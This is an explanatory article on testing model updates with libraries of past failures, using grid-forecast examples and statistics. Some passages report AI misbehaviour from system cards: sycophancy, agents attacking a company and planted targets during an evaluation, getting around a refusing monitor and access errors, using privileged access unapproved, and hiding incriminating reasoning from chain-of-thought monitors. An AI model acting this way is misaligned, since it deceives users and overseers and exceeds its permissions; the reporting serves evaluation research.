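A forecaster can reduce this figure without learning anything about demand. Suppose an operator schedules 25,000 megawatts and needs a reserve of 3,000, or 12% of the schedule. If the forecaster adds 1,753 megawatts to every forecast, the schedule rises to 26,753 megawatts and the required reserve falls to 1,247, or less than 5% of the schedule. But the operator still has to provide 28,000 megawatts in total.

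Hong and Lee found this kind of inflation in models trained to avoid large under-predictions and to produce a range of forecasts for different levels of risk. Large errors became less common, but in a severe case the average bias rose from +109 to +1,862 megawatts. Hong and Lee call the apparent improvement "fake safety".

They recommend reporting the bias and the share of hours with over-predictions alongside the required reserve, and they penalize excessive bias and over-prediction during training. A tester can also subtract each model's average bias, estimated on separate data, before comparing the reserves. If the more cautious model then loses its advantage, that advantage came from the higher schedule, which the operator could have produced by adding a fixed margin to the old forecast.

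## How is a library of failure cases built and maintained?

To add each event to a failure library, testers have to find the error, establish the correct answer, and save enough information to repeat the forecast with later versions of the model. The example below follows these steps for a power grid, using invented numbers.

### From an overload to a test case

Suppose a model forecasts the flow on every line of a regional grid one hour ahead, using the demand at each substation, the generator settings and a list of the lines in service. Operators shift generation whenever the model forecasts a flow above a line's thermal limit. On a January evening with line 31 out of service, the model forecasts 106 megawatts on line 47, which has a limit of 120. The actual flow reaches 130 megawatts and stays there for 25 minutes before the operators notice.

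A program detects forecast errors by comparing each forecast with the meter readings that arrive an hour later. If operators reported the errors instead, they would mostly report the ones that caused visible trouble.

An engineer then confirms the correct answer, because the meter on line 47 might be faulty. An exact power-flow calculation gives 129 megawatts, so the overload was real. Without this check, a wrong answer could enter the library, and later versions would have to repeat the mistake to pass. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collects a deployed language model's errors, retrains the model and tests the result. In one of the paper's examples, the errors included a request about the day's weather that someone had labelled as a question about a replacement card.

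The model missed the overload because the latest reading from substation 22 had not arrived and the software that prepares the input had replaced it with zero. The true demand there was 60 megawatts. About 40% of that, or 24 megawatts, flows over line 47, which accounts for the whole error.

By the next morning, the company's archive contains the missing reading. A tester who rebuilt the input from the archive would see the model forecast 130 megawatts and conclude that nothing was wrong. The library therefore has to keep the input as it was at the time of the forecast, including both the raw readings, with the gap marked, and the processed values that the model received. A tester couldn't use the processed values alone to check a repair to the software that fills the gaps, because they already contain the zero.

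The finished record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 147 |
| Time | Forecast at 17:00 on 14 January 2026, for 18:00 |
| Forecast | 106 MW on line 47, no alarm |
| Correct answer | 130 MW by meter, 129 MW by exact calculation (limit 120 MW) |
| Kind of error | Miss |
| Found by | Automatic comparison with meter readings |
| Input | Raw and processed values saved at 17:00, with no reading from substation 22 |
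| Operating regime | One line out, heavy load, missing sensor reading |
| Severity | 2 of 3 (limit exceeded, but no damage or blackout) |
| Suspected cause | Missing reading replaced by zero; entering the true 60 MW raises the forecast to 130 MW |
| Pass criterion | Forecast above 120 MW and no higher than 140 MW on line 47 |
| Versions | Model 3.2, input software 1.8, network data of 2 January |
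| Status | Active, known to developers |

Before adding the case, the tester runs it on model 3.2. If the model again forecasts 106 megawatts, the record contains enough to reproduce the failure.

The lower bound of the pass criterion is 120 megawatts because operators act above that level. The upper bound stops a later version from passing with a forecast that is far too high. The tester should set both bounds before anyone starts a repair, or developers may be tempted to choose bounds that suit their new version.

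A language model can give a different answer each time it runs, so one correct answer may be luck. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes that a test case for an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, should pass only if every one of three to five runs succeeds. A model that still fails in 10% of runs has a 90% chance of passing a single run but only a 59% chance of passing five in a row.

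### Systems whose actions change what happens next

The grid model's forecast has no effect on the saved input, so a tester can run a new version on the same input. Testing a self-driving car this way is harder. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the other drivers might also have acted differently, and the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

Engineers often use simulation for this reason. They can reconstruct a crash on a computer, let the new version drive one of the vehicles, and check whether the crash still happens.

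Crashes between human drivers can also serve as cases, so a developer can build such a collection before its own cars have had any serious crashes. But a crash reconstruction contains an estimate of each vehicle's path, not the camera and radar data the system would have received. It therefore tests the system's driving decisions much better than its ability to recognize danger.

Some crashes are unavoidable for the car that gets hit, so "no collision" can be an unfair pass criterion. A fairer criterion would compare what the system did with what an attentive human driver could have done in the same position.

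AI agents present a similar problem. One version of an agent may look up a customer's purchase and then the refund policy, while the next version looks up the policy first. If the test plays back recorded responses in a fixed sequence, the new version gets the wrong document and fails, even though either sequence is acceptable. Song proposes replacing the real tools with stand-ins that match each response to its request, whatever the sequence. The stand-ins still can't answer a request that the old version never made.

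OpenAI has used a simulator to supply such missing responses when it retests coding agents. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that another language model, asked to tell the original record of a session from the simulated one, was right only 52.5% of the time, little better than guessing. However, a simulation can look realistic and still respond differently from the real software.

### Which events belong in the library

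A library needs a definition of a dangerous error, and a good basis for it is the decision that depends on the forecast. For the grid, an error is dangerous if a line exceeds its limit without an alarm. The definition should also include near misses. If the model forecasts 80 megawatts on line 47 and the actual flow is 118, the line doesn't overload, but the error of 38 megawatts is larger than the one in case 147. With slightly higher demand, the line would have overloaded without warning.

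The library should also include serious false alarms, such as one that led operators to cut off a factory needlessly. In some systems, most errors are false alarms. Atreja and colleagues examined a model that finds names of people, places and organizations in text. It marked 11,367 names that were wrong or not there and missed 1,890 real ones, so a library containing only misses would have left out most of its errors. For AI agents, Song also counts unnecessary refusals as errors, so that an agent can't pass by handing every difficult request to a person.

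Testers can select cases by how much harm an event did instead of by the size of a model's error. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) built the public collection of weather events in *Extreme Weather Bench* this way, searching disaster databases, news reports, scientific papers and lists from weather services for events that affected people. According to Brightband's description of the accompanying software, *Benchmarking weather and weather AI models using extreme events*, the collection has 329 cases from 2020 to 2024: 115 days of severe thunderstorms, 98 tropical cyclones, 56 atmospheric rivers (long bands of very moist air), 46 heatwaves and 14 freezes.

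The collection is suitable for comparing models because no model's errors determined the selection. But it depends on what people recorded. A day with severe storms only on the Canadian side of the border needed at least ten hail reports and one tornado report to qualify. For Australia, where the researchers had fewer reports, two reports of either kind were enough. They also dropped Mediterranean cyclones because the archive they used for the true storm tracks doesn't include them.

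For its Production Benchmarks, OpenAI instead selects conversations in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally. The conversations are modelled on difficult examples from real use. GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the harassment cases, while OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of the model's turns in representative conversations would count as possible violations of its harassment policy. The benchmark rate is much higher because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty.

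Another OpenAI test uses conversations in which users reported a factual error. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5's responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. Whoever sets the pass criterion therefore has to specify whether it applies to each claim or to the whole answer. The test also leaves out errors that users didn't notice, which may be the ones most likely to mislead them.

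### Matched quiet cases and variants

A model that always raised an alarm would pass the test on every miss in the library. Each miss therefore needs at least one quiet case, in which conditions were similar but nothing dangerous happened. If all the misses came from winter evenings and all the quiet cases from summer mornings, a model could pass just by telling the seasons apart.

Variants are versions of a failure case with some details changed, used to test whether a repair works beyond the original case. The table shows how quiet cases and variants of case 147 can reveal poor repairs. In all five cases, line 31 is out of service and the model has access to earlier readings.

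| Test case | True flow on line 47 | Correct result | Poor repair that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: no reading from substation 22 | 130 MW | Alarm | Leaving the gap as zero |
| Quiet case: same gap, but on a milder evening | 112 MW | No alarm | Raising an alarm whenever a reading is missing |
| Quiet case: substation 22 disconnected, so its zero is real | 106 MW | No alarm | Treating every zero as a missing reading |
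| Variant: no reading from another large substation | 130 MW | Alarm | Correcting only substation 22 |
| Variant: reading from substation 22 stuck at 10 MW | 130 MW | Alarm | Checking only for missing readings |

Song tested the same mistake in a small program that divides electricity demand between two data centres. Demand was 600 kilowatts, one site could supply 400, and the other had no capacity record. The original program treated the missing record as zero capacity and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The corrected program reported that it had too little information. In a matched case, the second site actually had zero capacity, and both programs correctly reported the shortage. Without that case, a program that never reported a shortage could also have passed the test.

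McGovern and colleagues include quiet cases, which they call marginal events, for heat, cold and severe thunderstorms. For temperature, they used a program to search ERA5 for regions larger than 200,000 square kilometres where temperatures stayed between the 16th and 84th percentiles for at least five days, then took a random sample. All the AI models had smaller errors on these events than HRES, the physics-based forecast. But during the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, only one AI model, AIFS, predicted the highest temperature better than HRES at every lead time, and none did better on the overnight low.

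However, these temperature cases are a weak test for false alarms because most of them are ordinary weather. A model that overpredicts temperatures only when heat is already building could still do well on them. Periods when a heatwave seemed likely but didn't develop would be a harder and more useful test.

The quiet cases for thunderstorms are closer to the real events. They are days in the United States and Canada with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports. The researchers avoided days without any reports, partly because clear days would be too easy. The AI models generally forecast too much risk on the chosen days, though some of that risk may have been real, since the researchers allowed a few hail reports and ignored wind reports.

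Changing a case can also change its correct answer. Atreja and colleagues give the example of a maths problem in which someone has replaced "bought" with "didn't buy" but kept the old solution, which a typing error would have left valid. For the grid, a tester can recalculate the flow for every variant with an exact solver, but a changed version of a past heatwave never happened, so there is no observed outcome to use as the correct answer.

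### Near-duplicates

One event often produces many similar errors. If line 47 stays overloaded for three hours and the model misses it in each hourly forecast, the library should count one failure and attach the other two forecasts to it. Otherwise a long event can outweigh a shorter, more dangerous one in the score. McGovern and colleagues treat each heatwave as a single case. They start with a box around the affected area and move each side outward one degree at a time until fewer than half of the grid points along that side meet their definition of a heatwave.

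Separate events can also share a cause. In their main example, Atreja and colleagues collected 453 failures of a model that sorts requests to a virtual assistant into 30 categories. Questions about flights and about replacement cards often begin with "how long", and the model put 62 of them in the category for questions about the time. These make up 14% of the failures, so one repair could raise the score by 14 points and give the impression of broad progress. Reporting the number of repaired causes alongside the number of repaired cases avoids this.

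### A failure without a single wrong answer

Some failures are general tendencies in which no single answer is clearly wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review.

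The update generally did well in tests on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release the update because users had responded well. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

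User ratings were a poor safeguard here because people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also added these ratings to the model's training, which may have contributed to the problem. A useful test would need many conversations, and a rule for scoring them because praise and agreement are sometimes appropriate. It would also need cases in which the user is right, so that a model couldn't pass by always disagreeing.

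Three months after OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results for conversations that resemble real use and could provoke a bad response. The sycophancy score (lower is better) was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

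The comparison used the latest version of GPT-4o, not the April update that OpenAI had withdrawn, so the scores don't show whether the new test would have caught that update. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training. If the test relies on a similar score, the model may have learned mainly to avoid what the scorer counts as sycophancy. Testers could check this by asking people to judge a sample of the conversations.

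### Cases withheld from developers

Developers who know a case can make a model pass it without solving the underlying problem. Song therefore proposes to keep part of the library secret and use it only before a release. If a developer has to inspect a secret case to find a fault, that case moves to the open part and a new one replaces it. All forecasts from the same event should stay in the same part, because a near-duplicate in the open part would reveal the secret case.

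Song also proposes that every repaired incident become a permanent test. Experts first remove private information from the record and turn it into a case that anyone can reproduce. Developers use this case during the repair, and it then joins the release test set. The case can't count as secret under Song's rule on inspected cases, because the developers have already seen it. Secret cases have to come from incidents that developers haven't studied, or from variants that someone else has prepared.

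In the main example by Atreja and colleagues, a virtual-assistant model classified 2,546 of 2,999 requests correctly, or 84.9%. Their program trained a new version on 1,254 examples, including corrected versions of failed requests, and then tested it on all 453 failures. The new version got 450 of them right. The paper's summary describes this as an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all the requests and the second covers only the old failures, on which the old version scored zero by definition.

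The program also paired the failures with 198 requests that the old version had classified correctly, and the new version got 197 of these right. This check is useful but small. Even if the 198 requests were a random sample, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.8%, which would be about 70 new errors among the 2,546.

In a separate experiment, the researchers created error logs for seven tasks and reserved 30% of each batch for testing. On the five tasks scored by the share of correct answers, the program's best version scored 16.5 to 43 points higher than a model retrained on all the logged data without checks. However, that data included many answers the researchers had deliberately left wrong. In a related test on maths problems, where every training example had a correct answer, the lead was only about 8 points. Much of the program's advantage may therefore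 come from confirming the answers before training on them.

After each round of retraining, the program also tests the new version on the previous round's failures and allows at most two new errors on each test set. Performance could still fall from one round to the next, although Atreja and colleagues conclude that it never can, and two errors per round could add up to 20 over ten rounds. The program might not detect this gradual loss because it looks back only one round. Keeping cases permanently, as Song proposes, would reveal it.

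Much of this is still untested:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pioneer Agent repairs nearly all recorded failures | Measured: 450 of 453, but corrected failures were part of the training data |
| Pioneer Agent preserves correct behaviour | Measured: 197 of 198 sampled requests |
| Pioneer Agent never gets worse from one round to the next | Not guaranteed by its rules |
| Song's tests distinguish missing data from a real zero | Measured on three cases, without a language model |
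| Song's release tests stop an update that scores better overall but leaks personal data | Illustrated with invented numbers |
| Song's permanent and secret cases keep an AI agent reliable | Proposed, not measured |

### Correcting and retiring cases

Even a carefully checked library will contain mistakes. On OpenAI's Production Benchmark for hate speech, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text. Its rules allow these translations, but the test had counted them as failures.

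After correcting a case, testers should rescore the older versions too. Otherwise only the new version benefits from the correction. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, a set of health questions on which longer answers tended to score higher. It introduced an adjustment for length and recalculated the scores of four older models. The adjustment moved GPT-5.1 from the highest score of the five models, 64.2, to the lowest, 50.9.

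A case may also become outdated. If the grid company replaces line 47 with one that can carry 150 megawatts, a flow of 130 megawatts is no longer an overload. The tester can change the pass criterion to a range around 130 megawatts, because the case still shows whether the model handles a missing reading correctly. If the company removes the line, the tester should retire the case but keep its record and the reason for retiring it. Song requires a review before any case is retired, and forbids dropping one just because a new version of the model fails it.

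OpenAI planned to stop publishing an older set of disallowed requests because recent models answered almost all of them acceptably. It also removed two image tests because others covered the same harms, and suspended two more because of problems with their grading. Overlap and faulty grading are also good reasons to retire a failure case, but a high score is not. A test that every model passes can't measure progress, but testers keep case 147 to detect the return of an old error, and it can do that even after years of passes.

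A permanent library eventually becomes too large to run after every change, especially if each case needs several runs. Song suggests running 5% to 15% of the cases after each change and the full set less often. The smaller set would always include the safety cases and all repaired failures, so it would also keep growing unless testers regularly merge cases with the same cause.

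## What does a good score on past failures prove?

Passing most of a failure library does not by itself show that a new version of a model is better than the old version or a rival, that its developers have repaired the faults, or that it is safe.

### An unchanged model also passes

A model might fail each of 1,000 cases at random 10% of the time, as a language model could if its answers vary from run to run. One run produces about 100 failures, which a tester stores. If the tester reruns the same model on the stored failures, each has a 90% chance of passing, so about 90 pass. A new version identical to the old one would therefore seem to have fixed about 90% of the known failures.

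Some cases selected for a bad result were merely unlucky, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Most libraries mix lasting failures with unlucky ones. If the model fails case i with probability fᵢ, the expected number of failures in one run is Σfᵢ, and the expected number of cases that fail in both of two runs is Σfᵢ². The share of stored cases that fail again is therefore about

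Σfᵢ² / Σfᵢ

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 cases always fail and the other 950 each fail 5% of the time. The tester runs the model once and stores the roughly 97 cases that fail. When the tester reruns those cases on the same model, only about 52 fail again, so the model passes 46% of its past failures without having changed.

The tester can fix this by running each failed case several more times before storing it, for example by keeping only cases that fail at least three of five further runs. The original failure doesn't count toward the three, because it is the reason the tester picked the case. A case that fails 10% of the time meets this rule less than 1% of the time, while a case that fails 90% of the time meets it 99% of the time. In the mixed example, the rule would keep all 50 lasting failures and almost none of the others.

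A failure that occurs in one run out of ten can still be dangerous, for instance if a driving system fails to detect a pedestrian. Storing such a case with its measured failure rate is safer than discarding it. The tester should also rerun the old version whenever they score the new one. If both pass 90 of 100 cases, the new version has not improved on those cases.

The grid model in the previous section always gives the same forecast for the same input, so an unchanged version would fail every stored case. But retraining it on the same data from different random starting values changes some borderline forecasts, so a few stored failures pass while other cases outside the library begin to fail. Retraining the old version a few times shows how many passes to expect from chance alone.

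OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that the same effect could influence. It uses the conversations with user-reported factual errors described earlier, and measures whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Even the model that made the error might not repeat it in a second run. OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same conversations and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. That comparison is more informative than Astra's score alone. Rerunning the models that made the original errors would also show how many of those errors recur.

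### A library taken from one model's errors

A library of one model's failures is harder for that model than for others. In an invented example, testers ran an old and a new model on the same 1,000 cases, and both failed on 40 of them.

| Test cases | Number | Errors of old model | Errors of new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's failures | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| New model's failures | 120 | 40 | 120 |
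| Both sets combined | 180 | 100 | 120 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 100 | 120 |

A company that stores only the old model's failures will see the new model pass 60 of 100 and may adopt it, even though the new model makes more errors overall. A test set that combines both models' failures ranks them correctly because it leaves out only the cases that both got right, which can't affect the difference in their error counts.

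To build a combined set, testers have to run both models on the same cases and search equally hard for errors in each. Incident records rarely allow this, because people have used only the old model.

Researchers who build difficult tests face the same problem. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs for testing image classifiers. The researchers downloaded many pictures of familiar objects and deleted those that ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, classified correctly. Other networks also did badly on the remaining pictures, so many of them are hard in general. But ResNet-50's score is low because of the selection, so comparing it with another network's score would be unfair.

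*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that collecting examples that current models get wrong doesn't address the main faults of language benchmarks. A test can become harder without becoming a better measure of the ability it is meant to test.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of source model matters. They used 18 language models and four collections of questions, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two about common sense. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the text and removed the test questions that most of these classifiers answered correctly. They repeated this until few questions qualified for removal, then scored all 18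 models on the questions that remained.

Stronger source models generally produced harder tests for every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence collections, most models had answered 80% to 90% of the questions correctly. After filtering with the strongest source model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The scores were so close together that a few answers could change the ranking, and the order depended on which model was used for filtering. On the common-sense questions, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order again varied.

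A model also did much worse when it shared its pretrained network with the source model. A new version developed from an old model may therefore do worse on the old model's failures than an unrelated rival that is no better in ordinary use. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same disadvantage in two sets of questions that people had written to make particular models fail, but two sets were too few for a firm conclusion.

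The filtered tests also contained an unusually large share of questions on which human annotators disagreed. A failure library can develop a similar bias. Suppose that a yes/no test has wrong labels for 1% of its cases and that a model is wrong in 5% of all cases, independently of the labels. The tester will record real errors in 4.95% of cases and false errors, caused by wrong labels, in 0.95%, so about 16% of the recorded failures are cases the model got right. If the model's true error rate falls to 1%, that share rises to half. Checking the labels therefore becomes more important as a model improves.

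OpenAI's recent tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, show how a score can depend on which model the failures came from. For one fixed set, OpenAI instructed attacking models to write prompts that would defeat past GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these requests than Astra did, which OpenAI writes was expected given how the prompts were made. Astra may well be more resistant, but the size of its lead on this set is partly due to the choice of targets. Measuring that effect would require a set written to defeat Astra.

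### Repairs that cover only the stored cases

Developers often repair failures by training the next version of a model on corrected copies of them. A large neural network can memorize several hundred answers without learning the rule behind them. Such memorization could explain part of the near-perfect score of the virtual-assistant model that Pioneer Agent retrained. Testing the model on withheld cases and variants would show whether it does.

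A library can also become misleading if developers use it to choose between versions, even if no one trains on it. Suppose developers try 50 versions, each with a true pass rate of 80% on cases of a certain kind, and keep the one that does best on 100 stored cases. That version will pass about 88 or 89 of the stored cases on average, but 80% of new ones. This gap can grow if developers keep every small change that raises the score and build the next version on it.

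*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to limit this kind of overfitting. A program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out test set. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, so the developers learn little about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The program can return held-out scores only a fixed number of times before the developers need a new held-out set.

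Developers could use the same method to ask questions about the secret part of a failure library, but it works best with large test sets. On 100 secret cases, a pass rate of 80% already has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the noise it adds would hide many real improvements.

There is also evidence that people can reuse a test set for years without making it useless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for the ImageNet photograph collection, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking was largely the same, and improvements on the old set came with slightly larger improvements on the new one. If developers had merely been fitting their models to the old images, the later models should have lost their advantage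 on the new ones.

This result doesn't transfer easily to a failure library. The original ImageNet comparison used 50,000 images, enough that the best of 50 equally good versions would gain only about 0.4 points by luck, compared with more than 8 points on 100 cases. ImageNet researchers also normally kept the test images out of training, whereas developers study failure cases to fix them.

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, is an example of another way an old test can lose value. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the length-adjusted score rose by 1.3 points on HealthBench and by 4.2 points on HealthBench Professional, a newer set for clinical work. OpenAI reports that gains on the Professional set have predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on HealthBench have. It attributes the older test's decline to a limit set by noise in the scoring, not to overfitting.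 Testers can check a failure library the same way, by seeing whether model versions that gain on it also gain on new cases.

Some of OpenAI's other tests provide stronger evidence that a failure has been fixed. In July 2026, its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation included difficult problems from ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI later planted a second hidden text in the surrounding test equipment, where a model should not look, and checked whether models would attack that easier target.

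At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI says it built no training tasks to match this test, although it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. Astra's result therefore can't come from memorizing the incident. The test covers only two planted targets, however, and OpenAI warns that the result is limited evidence about other tasks.

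A repair can also disappear in a later version. OpenAI retested Astra on jailbreaks found in earlier testing, searched for new ones, and found it much more resistant than its predecessor. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as having observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI adjusted how readily the models refuse high-risk requests, which thezvi believes partly solved the problem.

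### Failures that nobody has recorded

Even a complete and lasting repair of every stored failure leaves the failures that testers have not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives an idea of how common these are. Suppose a company has recorded 200 failures and sorted them by type, and 30 of them are the only one of their type. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

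N₁/n = 30/200 = 15%

where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of recorded failures.

If the failures arrive independently from the same distribution, each of the 200 is equally likely to have arrived last. The last failure was of a new type only if no other failure shares its type, which is true of 30 of the 200. The chance that the last failure was of a new type is therefore 15%, and the chance that the next one will be is nearly the same.

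The estimate is itself uncertain. According to a formula published by the statistician Warren Esty in 1983, its standard error is approximately

√[N₁(1 − N₁/n) + 2N₂] / n

where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If there are 12 such types, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 22%.

The count has to come from the full record of incidents. A failure library often keeps only one case for each cause, and the formula would then give 100%. The count also depends on how types are defined. Ten failures from missing sensor readings, each at a different substation, could count as one type seen ten times or as ten types seen once.

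The estimate shows how little a perfect score on known failures can guarantee. Suppose a grid model makes one forecast an hour and fails on 2% of them, or about 175 a year. If developers fixed every known type of failure without causing new errors, about 15% of the failures would remain, so the model would pass every test in the library and still fail about 26 times a year. The formula doesn't measure how serious those failures would be.

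The figure also depends on the mix of failures staying the same. A new model version, a different group of users or a hotter summer can change that mix. If the company's error detection misses some kinds of failure completely, they never enter the record, so the figure leaves them out.

Two further tests of Astra show how narrow a good result can be. In the first, a separate model had just refused to let the tested model run a command it considered unsafe, and the test counted attempts to get around the refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. The second test counted attempts to get around an access error or a warning in the working environment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training was complete, so different amounts of practice on the test cases can't explain the contrast between the two tests. A tester who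 had run only the first test might have concluded that Astra respects every restriction.

### Hard conversations in OpenAI's system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. The Astra card includes the Production Benchmarks, which are the difficult conversations described earlier. OpenAI states that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

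OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August versions of that model, includes the same warning and detailed results. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced in ChatGPT. Each score is the share of responses that were acceptable. The last row comes from a separate test in which a simulated user responds to the model over a long conversation.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
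|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.967 | 0.901 |

Some of these sets may be small. The six models on the card all score 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906 on extremism, which fits 3, 4 or 5 failures in 53 conversations. If the set is that size, the drop from 0.943 to 0.906 would be only two more failures, and OpenAI does not count it as statistically significant. Even a perfect score on 53 conversations would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5% on conversations of this kind.

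The drop on simulated self-harm conversations was significant, and the share of unacceptable responses rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. It plans to investigate the difference.

Both results could be correct. If only one conversation in 10,000 is as difficult as the simulated ones, the increase raises the overall failure rate by less than 0.001 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary trial to detect. The simulations could also exaggerate a problem that rarely occurs with real users. A sample of real difficult conversations would distinguish the two explanations better than additional ordinary traffic would.

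OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Unlike a failure library, ordinary tasks can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has recorded. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour, though it sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

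Some of the drop in flags could also come from failures becoming harder to detect. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining each model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before acting. Other tests found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. The size of this effect in ordinary use is unclear, because OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade this kind of monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so.

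### What a pass does show

A pass is good evidence about the stored input itself. If the old version failed a case with probability f and the new version is no better on it, the chance of m passes in a row is (1 − f)ᵐ. The table shows how many passes bring this chance below 5%.

| Old version's failure rate on the case | Passes in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |

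These runs show that the failure rate has probably dropped, but not that it is zero. Nine passes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. If the new version is no better than the old one on a library of 100 cases, up to about five could still pass this test by luck, so a few passes among many failures are weak evidence of improvement.

A model that always gives the same answer to the same input only has to be run once on each case. If a new version of the grid model forecasts 130 megawatts on case 147, it no longer misses that overload when the reading from substation 22 is absent. If it also gives the right answers on the variants and quiet cases, the developers have reason to think it handles missing readings properly, at least in conditions like those they tested.

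Failing a past case can support a firmer conclusion than passing it. If the new version forecasts 106 megawatts from the same saved input, the old error is still present or has returned, no matter how accurate the version is on average.

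## How should regime results and past failures decide whether a new version is released?

Suppose a tester runs the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 910, so the new version looks slightly better. A case-by-case comparison gives more detail:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
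| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The new version repaired 40 errors but made 30 negative flips, which are errors on cases that the old version got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides negative flips by all cases, which gives a negative flip rate of 3%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 30/900, or 3.3%. The two rates differ much more when the old version was weak, so testers should state which one they use. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds another measure, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips, which here is 30 of 90, or a third.

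### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results like these in 1947. It uses only the 70 cases on which one version was right and the other wrong. If the versions are equally good, each of these cases is equally likely to be a repair or a new error. With b repairs and c new errors, the test statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c) = (40 − 30)²/70 ≈ 1.4

Equally good versions would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 1.4 is no clear sign of improvement. By an exact calculation, equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 28% of the time. The 95% interval for the net gain runs from a loss of 6 cases to a gain of 26. For the improvement to be clear, at least 44 of the 70 changed cases would have to be repairs, with at most 26 new errors.

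Like the earlier confidence intervals, the test assumes independent cases, not consecutive hours of the same outage.

### Where the new errors fall

McNemar's test counts every changed case equally, whatever its regime. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are line outages and all 30 new errors are among them.

| Regime | Cases | Old errors | Repaired | New errors made | Errors of new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
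| Intact network | 900 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Line outage | 100 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 90 |

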